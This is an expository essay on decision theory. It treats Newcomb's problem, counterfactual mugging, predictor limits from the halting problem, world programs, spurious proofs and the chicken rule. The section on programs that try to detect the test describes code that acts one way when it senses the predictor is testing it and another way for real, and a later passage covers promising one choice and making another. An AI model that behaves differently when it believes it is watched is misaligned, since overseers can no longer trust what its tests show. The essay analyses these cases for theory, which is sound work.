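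Nesov excludes several reasons for paying that would make the case easy. Omega is honest and will never return, so paying cannot earn you a reputation. You could not have signed a contract beforehand to pay, because you did not know about the game. The coin is deterministic, so you cannot console yourself that it landed heads in many parallel worlds.

A program has one decision to make here, and so there are two policies. A program that refuses earns nothing on either side of the coin. A program that pays expects

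½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950.

The six steps apply without change. When the coin lands heads, Omega needs the program's output for "tails", an input that the program will not receive. Nesov wrote that Omega "can compute the counterfactual truth" but did not say how. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai wrote the game as a short piece of code in which a function predicts the agent, but he left out the function's contents. The agent needs to look inside the function only to estimate its accuracy.

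The accuracy required is low. Let r be the probability that Omega correctly predicts the response to "tails", whichever response it is. Paying is better than refusing when

10,000r − 100 > 10,000(1 − r),

that is, when r exceeds 0.505.

Nesov ended by asking whether giving up $100 for a benefit that exists only in a case that didn't happen counts as winning. One commenter imagined the opposite toss, after which Omega tells you that you would have received $10,000 if you were the kind of person who pays. You would then wish you were, so the commenter concluded that you should be that kind of person now. Another commenter answered that the two outcomes are no longer equally likely, because the coin has already landed and you lost. The first commenter is judging before the toss, when paying is worth $4,950, and the second is judging after tails, when it is worth −$100. According to the LessWrong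 Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing, and updateless decision theory recommends paying.

In a symmetric variant, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and afterwards gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. A program that pays on both sides always gains $9,900, and one that refuses on both always gains nothing. A program that pays on only one side either loses $100 or gains $10,000, for an average of $4,950. Because the program that pays on both sides does well on every toss, it is harder here to dismiss it as one that would have done well with better luck. Paying the $100 still does nothing to earn the reward on that toss, since the reward depends on what the program would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

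The idea is a little older than Nesov's post. A comment on the post mentions that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported a similar case in 2007, which came from Josh von Korff, a physics graduate student. In that case, travelers in ancient Greece meet either a beggar or a god each day. The god gives a gold coin to those who would have given a penny to a beggar.

Other commenters added a being called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let p be the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. A program that pays Omega has an expected payoff of 4,950(1 − p) dollars, and one that refuses has an expected payoff of 10,000p dollars, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.331. The best policy depends on what the programmer expects the program to meet. An agent already facing Omega can object that meeting No-mega is no longer possible. But if she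 discards No-mega because of what she has learned, she needs a reason not to discard heads as well. An agent following updateless decision theory discards neither, but the theory doesn't specify exactly which beliefs she should start from.

### A perfect record is not enough

Step 2 is the weakest step in the argument. It requires the predictor to know what the program would do on inputs it may never receive, and a predictor could be right about every actual choice without knowing this.

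The difference doesn't matter in the standard problem, which has only one input, because the agent's actual choice is its whole policy. It can matter when the boxes are transparent. If a predictor always forecasts two-boxing and leaves the larger box empty for everyone, and everyone who sees an empty box takes both, then every forecast is correct. But some of these people may be conformists, who would have taken one box if they had seen the million. Under Drescher's rule they should have received the million, and the mistake would not show up in the predictor's record.

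The number of policies that fit the same record doubles with each input the record leaves out. If there are n inputs with two possible actions each, and the predictor knows the outputs for m of them, 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ policies remain. With ten inputs, knowing the output for one leaves 512 policies.

An outsider can test Drescher's predictor only on people who see a full box, all of whom will take just that box if the predictor is accurate. Someone who sees an empty box may say she would have left the $1,000 behind if the million had been there, but she can't now prove it. The predictor's success with the others is some reason to doubt her, if it used the same method on everyone. In counterfactual mugging, an outsider can check whether people pay on tails. On heads, Omega gives or withholds $10,000 based on what the person would have done on tails, which nobody will ever see.

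Nesov stipulates that Omega has the required knowledge. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* likewise has the perfect predictor forecast what you would do if you saw the million. For human beings, this assumes much more than that the predictor is always right. Someone who has watched you at the boxes many times may know your habits there but have no idea how you would react to something new. For a short program, it assumes little more, because a reader who can follow the code for the input "full" can follow it for "empty" in the same way. The reader also needs only the outputs that the rule uses, and Drescher's rule uses only one of the two.

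Knowing the policy may not be enough to forecast the act, either. Suppose a program waits until evening and takes one box only if the stock market has risen that day. The predictor can read this rule in the code, but to forecast the act it must also know what the market will do. If it predicts the market perfectly too, a program that sees a full box in the morning learns that the market will rise, which could be worth more than the million. The input in step 2 therefore has to include everything the program can react to.

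### Programs that try to detect the test

If the program can react to anything in its input, it might react to a sign that the predictor is testing it. Suppose that the boxes are opaque again, and that the program receives the input "test" when the predictor runs it and "real" when the money is at stake:

```
def D(sign):
    return "one box" if sign == "test" else "two boxes"
```

The payoffs depend on which output the predictor uses:

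| On "test" | On "real" | Predictor uses the output for "test" | Predictor uses the output for "real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Two boxes | One box | $0 | $1,000,000 |

D has the policy in the second row. It fools a predictor who only runs the test, but it gains nothing against one who also works out what D returns for "real". That predictor fills the box according to the output for "real", so D's response to "test" does not affect the payoff. Hiding the sign in a clock reading or a flaw in the wallpaper would not help, because both are part of the input, and the predictor can work out D's output for the input D will receive in the real room.

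*Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case* gives a similar example. A program prints "I will 1-box" if someone asks what it would do in Newcomb's problem, and takes both boxes when it faces the problem. The programmer who reads the code sees both instructions and leaves the box empty. The essay compares this program to a person who sincerely believes that she is a one-boxer but would take both boxes when the time came.

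A predictor with less information is easier to exploit. In another of the essay's scenarios, Omega's brain scanner is broken, so Omega asks you what you would do, fills the boxes according to your answer, and leaves. One-boxers and two-boxers would both advise you to promise to take one box and then take both, which gets you $1,001,000. This works because Omega learned your output for the input "Omega asks me" and treated it as your output for the input "the boxes are in front of me".

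In a third scenario, Omega has scanned your brain but could not scan your surroundings. It knows what you would do on your own, but not what you would do after talking to someone it has not scanned. You call two decision theorist friends, a one-boxer and a two-boxer, and promise to follow any advice they agree on. The money in the boxes depends on what you would have done without the call, so your friends' advice cannot affect it even indirectly. Taking both boxes therefore gets you an extra $1,000 whatever the scan showed.

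A predictor that relies on running the program has to reproduce every detail of the real input that might affect the program's output, but one that reads the code may not have to. If D checked the time, for example, a predictor reading the code would see that line and could work out what D would do at each time of day.

### When it matters whether the program runs

A causal agent already facing the boxes still has reason to consider whether it might be inside the predictor. Dawn Drescher argues that this uncertainty could lead causal and evidential agents to take one box even when they can see the million, because a predictor that tests both inputs runs the agent twice for every real choice. She is unsure whether such agents would recognize that they must make the same choice in the tests and in reality.

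When the predictor runs the program on the input "full", it may be showing the agent a box that doesn't exist. For a simple program, "full" is just an input value. But an agent that forms beliefs about its surroundings would believe something false, unless it takes the input to mean only "I see what appears to be a full box". A predictor that instead proves what the agent would do avoids this problem, because it doesn't have to run the agent.

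Finally, step 3 assumes that nothing inside the prediction counts toward the payoff. Someone who cares about what happens to simulated agents may reject this. In counterfactual mugging, suppose that Omega makes its forecast on heads by running the program with the input "tails", and that the programmer regards a simulated loss of $100 as being as bad as a real one. Paying is then worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × ($10,000 − $100) = $4,900,

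compared with $4,950 if Omega deduces the answer from the code. Paying still ranks first, but the two methods of prediction no longer give the same payoff. With a large enough simulated loss, the programmer would submit a program that pays only if Omega does not have to run it.

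## 2009 onwards: what can be predicted about a program

Ranking programs by what they earn requires a predictor that can determine what each program would return for every input it might receive. Computer scientists have proved that no predictor can do this for every possible program, but the proof doesn't rule out a predictor that only has to handle a restricted set of programs.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

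The halting problem is to tell, from a program's code and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Running the program doesn't solve the problem, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day or run forever.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to every non-trivial property of programs' behavior, meaning every property that some programs have and others don't. As *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) explains, all such properties are undecidable, which means that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program. For example, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it computes the function that adds one to a number.

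Taking one box is a property of this kind. Let P be any program, and consider:

```
def E():
    run(P)
    return "one box"
```

E returns "one box" if P stops, and returns nothing if P runs forever. A predictor that could tell, for every program, whether it will take one box could therefore solve the halting problem.

This means that no single method works for all programs. It does not rule out analyzing any particular program, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out. For example, a program whose only line is `return "one box"` is easy to predict.

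### What a predictor can still do

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the objection in an April 2009 comment on *Formalizing Newcomb's* (2009), a LessWrong post by the programmer Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote as cousin_it. He said that Rice's theorem prevents Omega from predicting all possible computations, but not from predicting humans. People are attached to their opinions about Newcomb's problem, so their choices may not be hard to guess. He added that a mind with an understandable reason for its final move is fairly easy to simulate at a high level, and that we do this whenever we imagine what someone would do.

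If someone takes one box because she wants the million, a predictor who has found that reason can ignore the rest of her brain, however complicated it is. This works only for people who have such a reason, so it would fail for Aaronson's daydreamer, who decides by counting the letters in a childhood memory. In the later thread *Is Omega Impossible?*, one commenter said that a limited predictor can certainly exist, because he had guessed people's choices in such problems slightly better than chance.

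A predictor can do much better with programs. If a program always halts, the predictor can run it to the end and read the answer. No general method can identify all the programs that always halt, but a time limit removes the need for one. A commenter on the 2009 post, JGWeissman, suggested giving participants an hour and treating anyone who exceeds it as a two-boxer, so that every program has a definite result. If the limit is N steps and there are k possible inputs, the predictor can write out a program's whole policy by simulating at most kN steps.

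It also matters whether the number of possible inputs is finite. Suppose the input can be any whole number n, and a program runs another program P for n steps, then returns "two boxes" if P has stopped and "one box" if it has not. This program halts on every input, so a predictor can work out its answer for any given n. But it takes one box on *every* input only if P never stops, and no general method can establish that. A predictor with a finite list of inputs to check avoids this difficulty.

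### The program that does the opposite

In his post, cousin_it sorted predictors by how they might work. One type simulates the participant. Another type does not simulate her, but scans her brain and always produces a forecast within a fixed time. He argued that the scanning type was impossible, because a participant could build the same scanner, use it on herself, and then do whatever it said she wouldn't. Here is the same idea as a program:

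```
def F():
    forecast = predict(F)
    return "two boxes" if forecast == "one box" else "one box"
```

A technique called quining lets a program refer to its own complete text. If `predict` returns "one box", F takes both, and if it returns "two boxes", F takes one, so the prediction is wrong either way. Turing's proof uses the same trick on a supposed halting detector, with a program that runs forever if the detector predicts it will stop and stops if the detector predicts it won't.

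Defying the prediction pays only if the predictor has filled the box, in which case taking both boxes earns $1,001,000. If the predictor has left the box empty, defying the prediction means taking only that box and getting nothing. As cousin_it joked, it would be "an impressive feat" to find out that Omega considers you a two-boxer and then take one box.

The contradiction depends on three assumptions: `predict` always returns an answer, the answer is always right, and F can run `predict` to the end. The third assumption is false if the predictor has more computing power than the programs it reads. Suppose each program has N steps to answer, and running out of time counts as taking both boxes. The predictor simulates each program for N steps and then checks the result, which takes more than N steps. F has to complete this calculation before it can react to the forecast, so it runs out of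 time. The predictor finds that F is still running at step N and correctly forecasts that it will take both boxes, so F gets $1,000.

Some advantage of this kind is unavoidable. In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied the halting problem to "deciders", meaning anything that takes in information and issues a decision, even a thermostat. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) summarizes his result for deciders with a time limit T. A single program can predict all of them, but any such program must sometimes take longer than T. Predicting a particular decider can still be quicker than running it, as with the program that added up the numbers from 1 to 100.

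Another physicist, David Wolpert, proved a broader limit in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017). For any device that infers facts about the world, there is something it cannot infer. A second device may be able to infer it, but an overseer that chooses between the two devices does not escape the limit, because the whole arrangement is a device too. The result holds even in a finite universe, and even for devices more powerful than any computer. A "perfect predictor" can therefore be perfect only for some class of agents, and that class must exclude agents who can find out the forecast and defy it. (The contrarian in the transparent version defies the forecast without computing anything, because the open box reveals it.)

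Another way out, proposed by a commenter called orthonormal, is for Omega not to offer the game to anyone for whom its calculations end in a contradiction. Slepnev objected that this limits how rational a participant is allowed to be. JGWeissman answered that a line of thought ending in a paradox isn't a winning strategy, so the participant loses nothing by giving it up. A third commenter, brianm, thought the issue made no practical difference, because for people who cannot build such a scanner, one that fails only when they turn it on themselves is as good as perfect.

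Yudkowsky asked why anyone would want to know the forecast before choosing. He thought people would work it out only so they could take both boxes, and that Omega would know this too.

### Agents that can out-compute the predictor

His remark applies even when the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Such an agent can easily calculate what the predictor has done. It then knows what is in the opaque box, and the dominance argument leads it to take both boxes. The predictor cannot follow all of the agent's calculations, but it only needs to understand that the agent will calculate the forecast and then take both boxes. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too slow to calculate the forecast might have taken one box and received the million.

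*Agents That Can Predict Their Newcomb Predictor* gives a formal version of this problem, drawing on a model by Slepnev. The agent and Omega both search for mathematical proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that whatever PA proves is true.

The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof that one leads to $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing. It performs the action in the first proof it finds, and takes both boxes if it finds none. Omega looks for a proof of what the agent will do and fills the box only if it finds a proof of one-boxing. The outcome depends on who has which axioms and whose search has a limit:

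| Agent searches | Omega searches | Agent takes | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | All PA proofs | One box | Full |
| All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | Both boxes | Empty |

In the first row, the agent's search must end, so PA can verify all of it step by step. The agent can then prove in ZFC that it takes one box exactly when PA proves that it does, which is exactly when Omega fills the box. So it finds a proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. As long as ZFC is consistent, it cannot find a proof that either action leads to $1,001,000, so it takes one box.

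In the second row, Omega's search must end, and the agent can verify that it does. If Omega has predicted one box, the agent proves that taking both leads to $1,001,000, and takes both. If Omega has predicted two boxes, the agent proves that taking both leads to $1,000, finds no proof of a higher payoff, and again takes both. Omega can prove in advance that the agent will take both, so it leaves the box empty.

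Computing power alone may not explain the difference. One commenter noted that in the second row the agent's axioms are too weak to prove that Omega's are consistent, and that two-boxing is arguably right for an agent without that assurance. The commenter still found the result worrying. The agent proves that one-boxing would earn nothing, but finds no proof that it would earn a million.

A program that returns "one box" without calculating anything gets the million, however powerful its computer is. Anyone writing a program for this problem alone would leave out the step that looks up the forecast. It is harder to write a general decision procedure that recognizes when to stop calculating.

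### The number-naming game

The same reversal occurs in a game that *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) attributes to Slepnev. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

A human plays against an agent that follows updateless decision theory and can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't know exactly how the agent works, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. If the human writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing. So the human writes 9 and gets $9, and the agent gets $1.

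The agent's best reply to any number h from 0 to 9 is 10 − h, so the human will receive h dollars and should choose the largest safe h. This is 9, because the agent can still gain a dollar by writing 1. If the human chose 10, the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0.

The human needs to know only that the agent will give the best reply to whatever it foresees. Suppose the agent does this with probability s and otherwise writes 5. If the human writes 9, they get $9 with probability s and nothing otherwise, for an expected 9s dollars. Writing 5 earns $5 in either case, so 9 is the better choice only if s exceeds 5/9.

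Soares and Fallenstein call the result "uncomfortable" because the better predictor does worse. They compare the human's position to a first-mover advantage. Although neither player sees the other's number before writing, the agent treats the human's number as fixed, and the human can rely on this.

If the agent always wrote 5 and the human knew it would, the human would also write 5, and the agent would get $5 instead of $1. But if the human didn't know and wrote 9, both would get nothing. If t is the probability that the human knows, always writing 5 is worth an average of 5t dollars to the agent, which is better than a certain $1 when t exceeds 0.2.

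### Programs that toss a coin

All the programs so far give a fixed output for each input, unlike a program connected to a physical source of randomness. Let r be the probability that such a program takes one box. A predictor can read r in the code but cannot foresee the random outcome. When r is one half, its forecasts will be right only half the time on average, so no predictor can guarantee even 51% accuracy on every program that might use such a source.

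Some choices only seem random. Neal gives the example of a person who takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She probably doesn't know the total until she works it out, but a predictor who knows her number and her plan already knows the total.

What should a predictor do with a program that really does randomize? Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty. Neal finds this restriction unmotivated, and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms. Aaronson's predictor fills the box with probability r. A third possibility is to fill it whenever r exceeds one half. The expected payoffs are:

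| r | Empty if the program randomizes | Filled with probability r | Filled if r exceeds ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.2 | $800 | $200,800 | $800 |
| 0.51 | $490 | $510,490 | $1,000,490 |
| 0.8 | $200 | $800,200 | $1,000,200 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Aaronson had calculated that, under his rule, the expected payoff is highest at r = 1. The forecast and the choice are separate draws with the same odds, so they agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². Neal points out that at r = ½ the predictor is right only half the time, even though it has read the program perfectly.

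This rule also shows how the two sides of the original dispute can be making different comparisons. For any fixed r, the program's toss is independent of the predictor's, so once both tosses have happened, taking both boxes would be worth $1,000 more. But across programs with different values of r, the ones that take one box more often find the million more often. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the two standard recommendations assume different relationships between choice and prediction. Neal objects that one of their two interpretations makes the choice and the prediction statistically independent, which removes the predictor's skill, the defining feature of the problem.

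*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) applies a similar rule to a human participant, Alice. The predictor uses its data to estimate how likely she is to take one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. If she believes the predictor knows no more about her coming decision than she does, her choice gives her no new information about its estimate. She should then expect to do better by taking both boxes, but by taking one if she believes its data make it nearly omniscient. The setup becomes the original problem when the predictor knows her decision process and all its inputs.

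Under the threshold rule, a program with r above one half always finds the box full. It gets the million for certain, and an extra $1,000 with probability 1 − r, so its expected payoff is

1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − r).

The expected payoff rises as r gets closer to one half from above, approaching $1,000,500. There is no best program, because for any r above one half, a smaller r that is still above one half earns slightly more. At exactly one half, the box is empty and the expected payoff is $500.

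Trying for the extra $500 is risky. If r is just above one half and the predictor misreads it as one half or less with probability e, the expected payoff is about 1,000,500 − 1,000,000e dollars. Assuming the predictor never misreads a program that always takes one box, a programmer should therefore prefer r = 1 if e is greater than 1 in 2,000.

Randomizing can also break one of Neal's conditions for a Newcomb problem, which is that the forecast must be equally likely to be right whether the participant takes one box or both. Suppose half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart will forecast one box for the first group and two for the second, and will be right 80% of the time for each. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can deduce that the opaque box is full. The forecast is then certain to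 be right if she takes one box and certain to be wrong if she takes both.

If the predictor forecasts a probability, some attempts to defy it no longer lead to a contradiction. Slepnev imagined a participant who detects the predicted probability q of taking one box and then takes one box with probability 1 − q. JGWeissman noted that a forecast of one half would then be correct, because 1 − ½ is also ½. But a program that always takes both boxes when q is at least one half, and one box when q is lower, still makes every forecast wrong.

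The same program can earn $490 or $1,000,490 depending on what the predictor does with r, so the problem has to specify the predictor's rule. Under some rules, randomizing beats every fixed choice. Hoang describes a predictor that puts a prize in one of n closed boxes. When its rule is applied to programs, the predictor finds the probability that the program will pick each box, then puts the prize in the first box whose probability of being picked is 1/n or less. With ten boxes, a program that always picks the same box never gets the prize. A program that picks each box with equal probability gets it a tenth of the time, and no program can do better.

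## 2009 to 2026: writing the whole problem as a program that calls the agent

A program's earnings depend on the predictor's exact rule, so a precise statement of the problem has to include the predictor. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed writing the entire situation as one program, known as a world program, which calls the agent's code wherever something depends on what the agent does. Much of the later work is about how an agent that can read the world program should choose its own output.

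### Dai's proposal

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks the reader to imagine being the source code S and having to choose its output Y for the input X. Dai compares what follows from S returning Y with what follows from S returning something else. Running S wouldn't help, because the question is what S should be. If you know a program P that calls S on X, you can trace how the choice of output affects the rest of P's run.

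Dai treats the physical universe as a program of this kind, with S inside it. The agent looks for every place where the program depends on S's output for X, then returns the output that makes the program run the way the agent prefers.

An agent that is unsure which program describes its universe can consider a list of them, P₁, P₂ and so on. For each output Y it calculates

Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) U(E₁, E₂, …),

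where E₁ is a complete history of P₁'s run, U is the value of the histories taken together, and P_Y is their probability if S returns Y. It returns the Y with the highest total.

The agent never revises its probabilities for the programs when it receives X. Dai uses an urn with five red and five white balls to show that such an agent can still learn from experience. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color that comes up. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An agent that revised its beliefs after every draw would give the same answers.

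Dai did not explain the hardest part, which is where the probabilities P_Y come from. He assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" that supplies them. He listed as open problems how to handle uncertainty about mathematics and how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

### Newcomb's problem as a world program

The standard problem takes only a few lines:

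```
def world():
    forecast = agent()
    big_box = 1000000 if forecast == "one box" else 0
    choice = agent()
    return big_box if choice == "one box" else big_box + 1000
```

The first call to `agent()` is the prediction and the second is the real choice. Both calls run the same code with no input, so they return the same answer. The program returns 1,000,000 if that answer is "one box" and 1,000 if it is "two boxes".

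In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Vladimir Nesov replaces the first call with `agent2()`, a differently written program that gives the same output as `agent()`. He also points out that world programs take no input, so each one always returns the same number. This raises the question of how an agent can control a number that is already fixed.

Nesov answers that the agent usually doesn't know the number, and that the agent itself determines what `agent()` returns. It can work out what the world program returns if `agent()` returns "one box", do the same for "two boxes", and then return the answer that leads to the better result. Because `agent2()` always returns the same answer as `agent()`, the agent's choice also determines the forecast.

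He warns against a version that seems more natural, in which the world program receives the choice as an argument:

```
def world3(choice):
    big_box = 1000000 if agent2() == "one box" else 0
    return big_box if choice == "one box" else big_box + 1000
```

An agent that thinks it controls only the argument will treat `agent2()` as fixed. It will find that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever the forecast was, which is the causal case for two-boxing. Nesov advises replacing the argument with a call to `agent()` and working out from scratch everything that depends on it.

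### An agent that searches for proofs

A few weeks before Nesov's post, Vladimir Slepnev described an agent that uses proofs instead of Dai's mathematical intuition. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), the agent has access to its own code and the world program's code. It searches all proofs up to a fixed length for statements of the form "if `agent()` returns a, then `world()` returns u". It then returns the action with the largest u it has found.

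In Newcomb's problem, the agent finds two easy proofs. If `agent()` returns "one box", substituting that value for both calls gives 1,000,000. If it returns "two boxes", the same substitution gives 1,000. Neither proof requires looking inside the agent's code. The agent therefore returns "one box" and gets 1,000,000.

The "if" part of the statement about two-boxing is false, because this agent never takes both boxes. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So it is also true that if this agent takes both boxes, it gets a billion dollars. What stops the agent from proving this and taking both?

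Suppose the agent did find such a proof. It can already prove that two-boxing pays $1,000, so the two results together would prove that it doesn't take both boxes. From this it could prove that two-boxing pays any amount, including more than it can prove for one-boxing. It would then take both boxes, and its axioms would have proved something false. So if the axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only truths, and the length limit leaves room for these extra steps, the agent can't find such a proof.

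The agent can therefore consider an action it will never take without running into a contradiction. Slepnev presented this as a way to make sense of the word "could" for a deterministic program that knows its own code.

A commenter asked what the proof search adds to the simpler method of replacing every call to `agent()` with a constant and seeing which constant earns the most. "Admittedly, not much," Slepnev replied, except that his agent would also detect a program like `agent2()`. He agreed that the method works only if the payoff depends on nothing but the agent's output. A world program that examined the agent's code, or timed it, could penalize any particular agent.

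### Taking $5 instead of $10

Slepnev's agent is safe because it compares all the payoffs it has proved and takes the largest. Other ways of searching can go badly wrong, even when the agent only has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that looks for a proof that the five pays more, and takes the ten if it finds none. Here is a simplified version:

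```
def world():
    return agent()

def agent():
    if provable("agent() == 5 implies world() == 5, and "
                "agent() == 10 implies world() == 0"):
        return 5
    return 10
```

If the agent searches for long enough, it will find a proof that the $10 bill is worth nothing and take the $5 bill. This is surprising, since the $10 bill is obviously worth something.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. For any statement P, if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then they also prove P.

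Let P be the statement in the agent's code, and suppose P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true, because taking the $5 pays $5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and a conditional with a false premise is true. So if P is provable, P is true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this, so by Löb's theorem they prove P.

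The proof is correct. If this agent takes the ten, it gets nothing, but this is true only because it never takes the ten. Decision theorists call such statements spurious counterfactuals. Thinking longer doesn't help the agent, because its own choice makes the statement true.

Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger for such agents. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), he describes an agent that accepts proofs from outside, checks them, and acts on any valid proof that an action is best. Someone can feed it a valid proof that taking $5 is best.

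It could also happen by accident. Suppose the world program carries out a long calculation before paying out the $10. A genuine proof that taking the $10 is better must work through the calculation, but a spurious proof that taking the $5 is better can skip it. An agent that looks for short proofs first may therefore find the spurious one first.

People don't seem to have this problem. In a comment on *Decision Theory* (2018), Abram Demski describes someone who knows that she will take the $10. Asked what would happen if she took the $5, she might give an absurd answer, such as that she would have to be blind. This does no harm, because she still takes the $10. A formal agent, however, can take the $5 because of an absurd belief about taking the $10.

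### Playing chicken with the universe

The best-known repair came from Nesov, who worked it out in 2011: "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev built it into an agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). This agent can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that tells it whether its axioms prove a given statement. It follows three steps:

1. If the axioms prove that the agent will not take some action, take that action at once.
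2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u for which the axioms prove "if `agent()` returns a, then `world()` returns u".
3. Return the action with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls the first step playing chicken with the universe. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the axioms proved that one-boxing pays $42. They also prove that it pays $1,000,000, and it can't pay both, so they would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. The agent would then take one box, and the axioms would have proved something false. Sound axioms can therefore prove only one payoff for each action. The agent finds $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two, and takes one. For the same reason, it can't prove that the $10 bill is worth nothing.

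If the axioms are sound, the agent never carries out the first step, but including that step in the code is enough to prevent the misleading proofs. The oracle also removes the 2010 version's limit on proof length. Slepnev disliked that limit because nothing in the world program determines what it should be.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows that an agent's choice can depend on the order in which it searches for proofs. His agent checks the possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. If the first payoffs it checks are $0 for the ten and $5 for the five, then by his theorem it takes the five. More generally, it takes the five if the first payoff it checks for the ten is below both $5 and the first payoff it checks for the five.

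He proves that only one kind of search guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs are. For every action, the agent must first look for a proof that the action yields the highest payoff any action could have, or an infinite payoff if there is no highest. This works like the chicken rule, because the agent could wrongly prove the top payoff for an action only by proving that it won't take that action, and it would then take it. The agents that searched first for a proof of $1,001,000, and then for smaller amounts, used this order.

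Benson-Tilsen is not entirely happy with the rule, because the agent is sabotaging its knowledge of itself. An agent that could rewrite its own code might delete the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities. If such an agent is certain that it won't take the ten, it has to divide by zero to calculate its expected payoff given that it does. It could be programmed to take any action to which it assigns probability zero, but in one framework this might only make the probability infinitely small instead of zero.

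Even with the rule, an agent can misjudge an action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* has an example involving Peano arithmetic (PA):

```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        return 10 if PA_is_consistent else 0
    return 5

def agent():
    if PA_proves("agent() == 1 implies world() == 10"):
        return 1
    return 2
```

PA is consistent, so returning 1 would pay $10. But PA can't prove its own consistency, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel's. If PA proved the statement the agent is looking for, the agent would return 1. PA could then prove that the agent returns 1, and therefore that PA is consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that if the agent returns 1, PA is inconsistent and the payoff is zero. The agent therefore returns 2 and gets $5.

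Adding the chicken rule would not change the result. PA never proves that the agent won't return 1, so the first step doesn't apply. PA proves only that if the agent returns 1, PA is inconsistent, which is enough to make the better action look worthless.

### Uncertainty, experiments and surgery

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent can't reliably avoid these problems by never being completely sure what it will do, because uncertainty doesn't guarantee sensible beliefs about the actions it rarely takes. They describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly, because it would be malfunctioning if it did. If this is why it goes left, its reasoning is flawed, since the right-hand path might be better.

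The agent could instead learn from experience by occasionally taking an action at random. This method, known as epsilon-exploration, works only if the agent can't tell in advance when it will experiment. But an action may have different results when it is a rare surprise than when it is a habit. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her source code. She might benefit from stealing once as a random experiment, because the interviewer may not foresee it or hold it against her, but she wouldn't get the job if stealing were her policy.

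Newcomb's problem has the same trap. Suppose the predictor foresees an agent's usual choice but not its experiments. A one-boxer that occasionally takes both boxes will find $1,001,000 in them, so two-boxing will look better. Once it switches, the big box will be empty. Two-boxing will then earn $1,000 a round and its experiments with one-boxing will earn nothing, so it will keep two-boxing. In a comment on *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant made the related point that giving an agent a truly private source of randomness lets it implement causal decision theory.

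Another repair changes what the agent may infer from its own choice. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses an early form of the problem, which came from Gary Drescher. An agent has actions worth 1, 2, 3 and so on, and has found that action 7 is worth 7. It then considers action 6, which is worth 6, but reasons that since it always chooses the best action, action 6 would have to be worth at least 7 if it chose it.

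Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, blocks this inference. The agent supposes that its decision formula has a certain output, treats that output as independent of whatever produced it, and works out only what follows from it. The agent can therefore no longer reason backward from the choice of action 6 to its value. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast and the choice both follow from the output, so the agent changes both together and takes one box.

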